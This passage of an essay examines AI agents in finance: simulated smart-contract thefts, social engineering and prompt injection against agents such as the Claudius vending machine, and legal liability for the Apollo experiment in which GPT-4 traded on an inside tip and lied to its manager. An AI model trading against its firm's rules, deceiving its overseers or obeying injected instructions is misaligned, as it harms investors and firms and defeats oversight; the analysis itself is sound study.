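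The bots also differ from Levine's stressed banker, because nobody pressed them for better results and they didn't lie. Goldstein notes that investigators detect collusion between people by looking for explicit communication or shared intent, and these bots sent no messages.

### Crypto theft at a profit of $218

On December 1, 2025, Levine joked that the generic AI business model is to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money and then do that. The next day, in *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, Levine (2025) discussed AI agents that do exactly what somebody asks, and proposed that the superintelligence's answer should be "steal everyone's crypto."

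He finds this funny, but he also has good reasons. Stealing crypto means moving it from one blockchain address to another, so a program can do it all without a bank account or any legal existence. A lot of crypto also sits in smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. People make mistakes when they write these programs, and a computer that can keep searching is well suited to finding them.

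The column was about a test by Xiao, Killian and colleagues, who worked in a research program at Anthropic. They collected 405 smart contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025, and asked AI agents to find the flaw in each and take the money in a simulation. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds, according to Anthropic's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025).

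The models might have read about the older thefts, so the team looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves had attacked after March 1, 2025. Three models between them succeeded on 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 17 contracts and $4.5 million. (Its knowledge ran to June 2025, so it may have read about some of them.)

The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws and ways to take $3,694. GPT-5 did it for $3,476 in computing costs, leaving a profit of $218.

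Levine loved this number. It looked to him as if the computer had thought just enough to steal more than its thinking cost. The two amounts were surely close by coincidence, since GPT-5 went through the whole set at about $1.22 per contract and happened to find two it could exploit. But he is right that theft by AI is worthwhile once the amount stolen exceeds the computing bill, and he suspected that a more expensive search would find flaws this one had missed.

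The sum that leading models could steal from the 2025 contracts had doubled roughly every 1.3 months over the previous year, although Anthropic expected this growth to level off eventually. Those models are now a year old. The AI also found a flaw in a contract whose anonymous developer the researchers couldn't reach. Four days later, a human attacker used that flaw to take about $1,000.

The agents carried out the simulated thefts that the researchers asked for, so this isn't misalignment in the usual sense, though such agents would be very useful to a thief. GPT-4, by contrast, broke its employer's rules at WhiteStone.

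### Flattering the vending machine

Thieves can also target the AI. Levine wrote for Bloomberg in February 2026 that real hackers trick people more often than they search code for mistakes, the method shown in films. They phone a company's IT department, claim to be the chief executive, say that a helicopter is about to take off and demand a new password. If the company has 10 human employees and 50 AI agents, they can try the same thing on the agents. Levine suggests befriending the agent first, then telling it that its boss will reward it for sending you all the money and fire it if it doesn't.

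Levine quotes a mild example from MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. A comment praised a post by Agnes, an AI assistant at the market research firm xpolls.ai, then told it to recommend a company's voice agent to Agnes's owner, warning that the owner might otherwise lose faith in Agnes and shut it down. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider slips instructions into the text an AI reads. Agnes apparently recognized the attack and wrote a blog post about it.

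Levine's favorite target is a vending machine run by AI. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Futurism quotes Claudius's instructions to "generate profits" by stocking popular products and to avoid going bankrupt. Claudius could search the web, set prices, email suppliers and chat with customers.

An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then asked for them too. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claudius lost the most money by buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also gave things away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius." In September 2025 a cube inscribed "This is weird" arrived on Levine's desk without a note, as he recalled in Bloomberg's *Trump Media Discovers Nuclear Fusion* (2025). Anthropic's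 best guess was that Claude had sent it because Levine had written about the shop.

Levine thinks there is something deep in this. A normal vending machine would never give away a tungsten cube, because its programming is too rigid, but you have probably met a person who would if you asked nicely. If a company wants a machine to handle real situations the way an intelligent person would, it runs the risk that people will flatter or bamboozle the machine.

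This explains the shop's losses well, but the risk is easier to limit than it sounds. The model could choose the stock and chat with customers while an ordinary program, which flattery wouldn't affect, blocked any sale below cost. Someone would have to decide in advance which rules should have no exceptions, and the shop would occasionally have to turn down a sensible discount.

In the second phase of the project, Anthropic had Claudius report to an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, whose job was to give it "more pressure to perform." Cash could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, though Claudius could easily meet that target by giving the items away. This remedy is slightly alarming to anyone who has read Levine on banks, since pressure came before GPT-4's insider trade and sales targets came before Wells Fargo's fake accounts.

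The *Wall Street Journal* tried a Claudius machine in its newsroom for three weeks, and the machine ended more than $1,000 in the red (Toohey, *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering*, 2025). FlowingData's *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025) describes one of the tricks. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was violating a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. This was a stress test in which reporters tried to break the machine, so an ordinary office would probably lose less. But an agent with a large bank balance would attract people who try at least as hard.

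In February 2026 the crypto exchange Coinbase released a tool that lets AI agents hold funds, make payments and trade. White responded in *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material* by telling any agents reading the piece that they would earn the highest possible return by transferring all their assets to her.

Agents can also lose money without anyone tricking them. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot sent $250,000 instead of a small tip.

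## Who is responsible when an AI commits securities fraud?

Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, asked who will pay if AI models go rogue and enslave or wipe out humanity. He admitted that the question was perhaps not well formed, since nobody would be left to sue if an AI wiped out humanity. At the time, insurers had refused to give OpenAI and Anthropic comprehensive cover for AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover against lawsuits that could run into the billions, and was considering using its investors' money for the rest.

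Levine doesn't seem to have addressed the narrower question of who is liable when an AI trades on a tip. In *The Robots Will Insider Trade*, he compared GPT-4 to a stressed employee but didn't discuss the law. He has, however, written a lot about how readily American shareholders sue.

### Everything is securities fraud

In *Nothing Is Securities Fraud?*, Levine (2025) explains one of his favorite themes, that everything is securities fraud. When something bad happens at a US public company, its stock falls, and lawyers sue on behalf of shareholders who say nobody warned them.

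For example, a company might describe itself as ethical and then turn out to have a sexual harassment problem. Harassment isn't securities fraud, but shareholders can say they bought the stock because they believed the company. Levine uses this example in *Private Markets Are the New Securities Fraud* (Bloomberg, 2025), where he also explains why private companies have less trouble. Their investors are mostly big institutions that can ask questions before buying. A public company's shareholders include ordinary people who rely on what it tells them, and its stock trades continuously, so someone will always have bought it just after a misleading interview.

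Levine applied the theme to AI early on. Willison (2023) quoted him as calling it unfair to sue a company for failing to foresee ChatGPT, then adding, "But now everyone is on notice!" He predicted that a company would be sued if it still didn't warn its shareholders and then lost business to AI.

Lawsuits did come, but most made a different complaint. Fortune (2026) counted 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years and reported that a significant majority accused companies of overstating what their AI could do. Secretariat, the consulting firm behind the count, also has categories for undisclosed AI risks and for algorithms that fail in its *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026). The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) reports that a shareholder sued Upstart, which uses AI to decide who gets a loan, in April 2026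 after its updated credit model disappointed investors.

WhiteStone, the fictional firm in the Apollo experiment, could face a suit like this too. Suppose it is a public company and tells investors that its AI trader follows strict compliance rules. News of the insider trade gets out and the stock drops from $20 to $15. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at $20 has lost $5,000 and can argue that WhiteStone lied about its compliance rules. The court would ask what WhiteStone's executives knew when they made that statement, and wouldn't have to decide whether an AI can intend anything.

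That suit would compensate WhiteStone's shareholders for a misleading statement. It would not settle who is liable for the trade itself.

### The colleague and the manager

If Alpha, the GPT-4 trader, had worked at a real firm and bought real shares in Linear Group hours before a merger, investigators would probably have started with the colleague who supplied the tip.

Perhaps a friend at Linear Group had told the colleague about the merger over dinner. If the friend meant it as a gift, expecting the colleague to profit, the friend broke a duty to Linear Group's shareholders, and the colleague may be liable for passing the secret on. If the friend was only complaining about working late, the friend probably got no personal benefit, in which case this theory fails. The SEC could still argue that the colleague had betrayed the friend's confidence. Manabat explains this second theory with *O'Hagan*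 (1997), in which a law firm partner traded on a planned tender offer that he wasn't working on. He owed no duty to the company whose shares he bought, but the Supreme Court held that breaking a duty to the source of the information was enough.

The colleague also warned Alpha that management wouldn't approve of the trade. A defense lawyer would say this proves the colleague didn't want Alpha to trade. A prosecutor would ask why anyone would tell a trading program a secret it isn't allowed to trade on, and would point out that the colleague evidently understood the problem.

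Alpha's manager, Amy, is in a better position. She made an ordinary request for better results and didn't know about the merger. Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act makes people who control a violator share the liability, unless they acted in good faith and didn't induce the violation. Section 21A lets the SEC seek a penalty from a boss who knew or recklessly ignored that a subordinate was likely to trade on inside information, and did nothing to stop it.

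In both provisions, the subordinate is a "person," which the Act defines as a human being, a company or a government body. Alpha is none of these, so it is hard to see how Amy could be liable for controlling it. Even if Alpha were human, Amy could argue in her defense that it had lied to her. That defense would be much weaker if she had read its scratchpad and kept the shares.

### The firm

An employer is generally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs. If Alpha had been a human trader, WhiteStone would probably be liable for the trade even though management disapproved of insider trading and Alpha deceived Amy. Buying shares was Alpha's job, and WhiteStone got the profit.

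But the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as an employee. Under that rule, the trade is WhiteStone's own, but the program has no guilty mind to attribute to WhiteStone.

SEC Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, generally treats a trade as insider trading only if the trader was aware of the secret. A company can defend itself by showing that the individual who made the investment decision didn't know the secret, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent such trades. At WhiteStone, no individual made the decision. A court might therefore refuse to let WhiteStone use the defense, or it might look instead at the people who put Alpha in charge of the portfolio, none of whom knew about the merger.

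WhiteStone's more immediate problem is the law requiring US investment advisers and brokers to write and enforce policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of material nonpublic information. The SEC can bring a case over bad policies without proving that anybody meant to commit fraud, or even that an illegal trade took place. WhiteStone let a colleague send a merger tip straight to its trading system, and nobody had to approve the order that followed. The most likely outcome is probably a fine for weak controls.

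Manabat argues that existing duties are not enough to deal with the insider trading risk from AI, and that firms should write policies specifically for it. His suggestions include human approval of every action the AI selects, frequent audits, and separate AI licenses for teams that mustn't share secrets. He also suggests teaching employees not to pressure the models, which is unusual in a compliance manual but makes sense after the Apollo experiment.

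Levine is convincing about what firms should do, but less convincing about the gap in the law. If a firm knows that its AI may trade on a tip, a policy that ignores the risk hardly seems "reasonably designed" to prevent it. The existing duty to have a reasonably designed policy may already require much of what he proposes, though a firm can't be sure until a regulator or a court confirms this.

A written policy can also help regulators. In *SEC v. Panuwat*, a case about shadow trading, a court looked at the company's broad insider trading policy for evidence that the defendant had broken a duty. Manabat expects that a policy on AI could similarly help regulators pursue the people who use or direct the AI.

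WhiteStone's directors are less likely to be held liable. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, shareholders could accuse them of failing to oversee a known risk, but courts usually dismiss such claims as hindsight.

### The developer

A Rule 10b-5 case against OpenAI would be weak because it made GPT-4 but didn't trade, receive the tip or know about the merger. The SEC can pursue people who knowingly or recklessly help someone else commit securities fraud, but selling a general-purpose model to a bank falls well short of that.

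The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, might have changed this. It would have made anyone who "deploys or causes to be deployed" an AI model liable for what the model does, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The quoted wording clearly covers WhiteStone and might cover OpenAI. The bill didn't become law before that Congress ended.

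Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, read it as a bill against AI companies and opposed it in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). Economists usually want to hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Solowey argues that this is the securities firm, because it has a compliance department and knows what it is using the model for, while the developer would have to guard against every violation by every user. He also expects plaintiffs to sue the developer even when a user is directly to blame, because the developer has more money.

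He adds that product liability law wouldn't help much. In most of the US it covers injuries to people and property but not purely financial losses. It may also excuse a maker whose customer used the product abnormally, and Solowey thinks prompting an AI to break securities law might count as abnormal use.

This is persuasive when a user sets out to commit fraud. The Apollo trade is a harder case for him, because WhiteStone used its trader normally and the trader broke the firm's rules. WhiteStone is still best placed to keep merger tips away from Alpha, since OpenAI can't see who is passing information to whom. But the honesty training in *When Agents Collude* suggests that a developer may be able to make a model more honest for all its customers at once. That could be cheaper than having every bank learn to catch the same lie.

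California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit will test developer liability outside securities law.

### A guilty mind without a person

Alpha's scratchpad shows it weighed the risk of insider trading and traded anyway. If a human trader had written the same thing in a diary, it would be about the best evidence of scienter a prosecutor could get.

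But you can't put Alpha on trial. Police in Beverly Hills arrested a robot in 1982, according to *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, a speech Gary Gensler gave as SEC chair at Yale Law School in February 2024, but a model can't pay a fine or go to prison. A private plaintiff must prove that the defendant had scienter, and Alpha's scratchpad is evidence only about Alpha. The people and companies the plaintiff could sue may not have intended to deceive anyone.

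A court could attribute Alpha's reasoning to WhiteStone, as it might with a human employee's. This would be simple and would stop firms from escaping liability by replacing traders with software. But it would also make a careful firm liable for fraud that no human there knew about or wanted.

Or the court could ask whether WhiteStone's managers were reckless to use Alpha at all. *Can AI Act With Scienter?* raises this question about companies that use AI to draft disclosures for investors. Many courts define recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that presents a danger the defendant knew about or that was too obvious to miss.

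Gensler sorted harms into three kinds, which he took from a paper by the law professor Robin Feldman and the former SEC commissioner Kara Stein. Programmable harm comes from an algorithm someone built to defraud people, which is simply fraud. Predictable harm comes from using a model despite foreseeable risks, and Gensler wanted to know whether the firm had tested the model, set limits on it and monitored it. He had no answer for truly unpredictable harm, and left some of it to the courts.

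He thought most cases would be of the first two kinds for now. The Apollo trade looks predictable by his own standard, because he asked in his speech whether firms' safeguards account for models that "may strategically deceive users" and cited the Apollo study in a footnote. After that speech, a US bank would struggle to claim that nobody could have imagined such behavior.

Still, foreseeing a risk is different from recklessly ignoring it. Suppose a bank tests a newer model, finds that it trades on tips in one run out of 1,000, and has an employee review its orders. If the employee misses an order based on a tip, the bank may have been unlucky or a bit careless, but it probably hasn't committed securities fraud. Recklessness would be much easier to argue if there were no review and the model traded on tips 75% of the time, as in Apollo's original scenario.

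The FAIRR Act would have covered the careless bank too. Rauterberg (2025) points out in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* that the bill's exception for reasonable steps would have turned its strict liability into something close to a negligence standard.

Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, worries that such a rule would punish people for conduct they couldn't have foreseen. In the *NYU Journal of Law & Business*, she proposes a sliding scale of liability based on the AI's purpose, its autonomy, how predictable the harm is and how closely humans supervise the system. A company that let an autonomous AI prepare its stock market listing documents without meaningful safeguards would be strictly liable. If the AI only helped draft routine reports under close human supervision, a plaintiff would still have to prove scienter.

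Alpha acted alone and without supervision, so it presumably belongs near the strict end of the scale. But most real systems will be somewhere in the middle, and a firm would want to know where before it gets sued. Her objection to the FAIRR Act also seems overstated, since a firm that had taken reasonable steps against foreseeable harms would have had a defense.

After the July 2026 attack, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* whether anything can substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime. Under current US law, the closest substitute is a firm's duty to supervise.

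### Bots that never agreed to anything

The law is even harder to apply to trading bots that don't write down their reasons. Rauterberg and his colleagues trained algorithms to make money in a simulated stock market. Each algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on the average price at which shares traded.

Suppose Anacott Steel trades at $10 and an algorithm has a contract to sell a million shares at the day's average price. It buys 50,000 shares, which pushes the average up to $10.20. If it pays $10.20 for those shares and later sells them at $10, it loses $10,000 but makes an extra $200,000 on the contract, for a net gain of $190,000.

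The researchers' algorithms learned to do this on their own under two different training methods. A human who did it on purpose would plausibly be guilty of market manipulation, which requires scienter and a manipulative act, but the algorithms' designers had only told them to maximize profit. The other traders had little reason to complain, because the manipulating algorithm lost money to them when it pushed the price and they gained overall. People whose investments depended on the average price lost money.

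The law is even harder to apply to the colluding bots that Dou and colleagues studied. Each bot placed smaller orders than it would have under competition, which a trader is normally free to do. US antitrust law forbids agreements to restrain trade, but these bots never made one. Dropping the scienter requirement might not help, since a court would still need to find that the bots had broken some rule.

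Rauterberg wants regulators to rely less on punishing individuals and more on rules that shape the whole market, with lighter penalties that don't depend on intent. This works fairly well for his manipulating algorithms, because a regulator could penalize trading that distorts a benchmark whatever the reason. A rule against timid bots is less clear, because the SEC can hardly order a hedge fund to buy more of a stock.

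### Where the regulators stand

The SEC has become less ambitious about AI since Gensler's speech. He had proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, which it defined broadly enough to include Microsoft Excel, according to Manabat. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It has also said it will focus on traditional insider trading cases rather than novel theories, so it seems unlikely to seek a test case about an AI's state of mind.

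The SEC still inspects firms. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 SEC Division of Examinations Priorities* (2026) lists firms' use of AI among the areas that examiners planned to look at. Examiners check whether a firm tells the truth about its AI and has adequate policies for supervising it, according to AltsWire's *SEC Division of Examinations Unveils 2026 Priorities*. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reported that in June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, for the agency's views on AI agents at retail brokerages and raised "the accountability of AI developers".

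FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerages, first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025 and reminded firms that their existing obligations continue to apply, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). It has since asked brokerages for feedback on them. Some brokerages are looking at agents that generate trading strategies and execute orders, and FINRA worries about agents that exceed their authority or make multi-step decisions that are hard to trace, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026) reports that FINRA, in its latest guidance from December 2026, tells brokerages to tighten their AI controls.

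Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported in August that financial firms were using AI more than ever but few had clear policies on human oversight.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was blunter in November 2026, when it reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

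No US court or regulator appears to have dealt with a real version of the Apollo trade, in which an AI agent chose by itself to trade on inside information.
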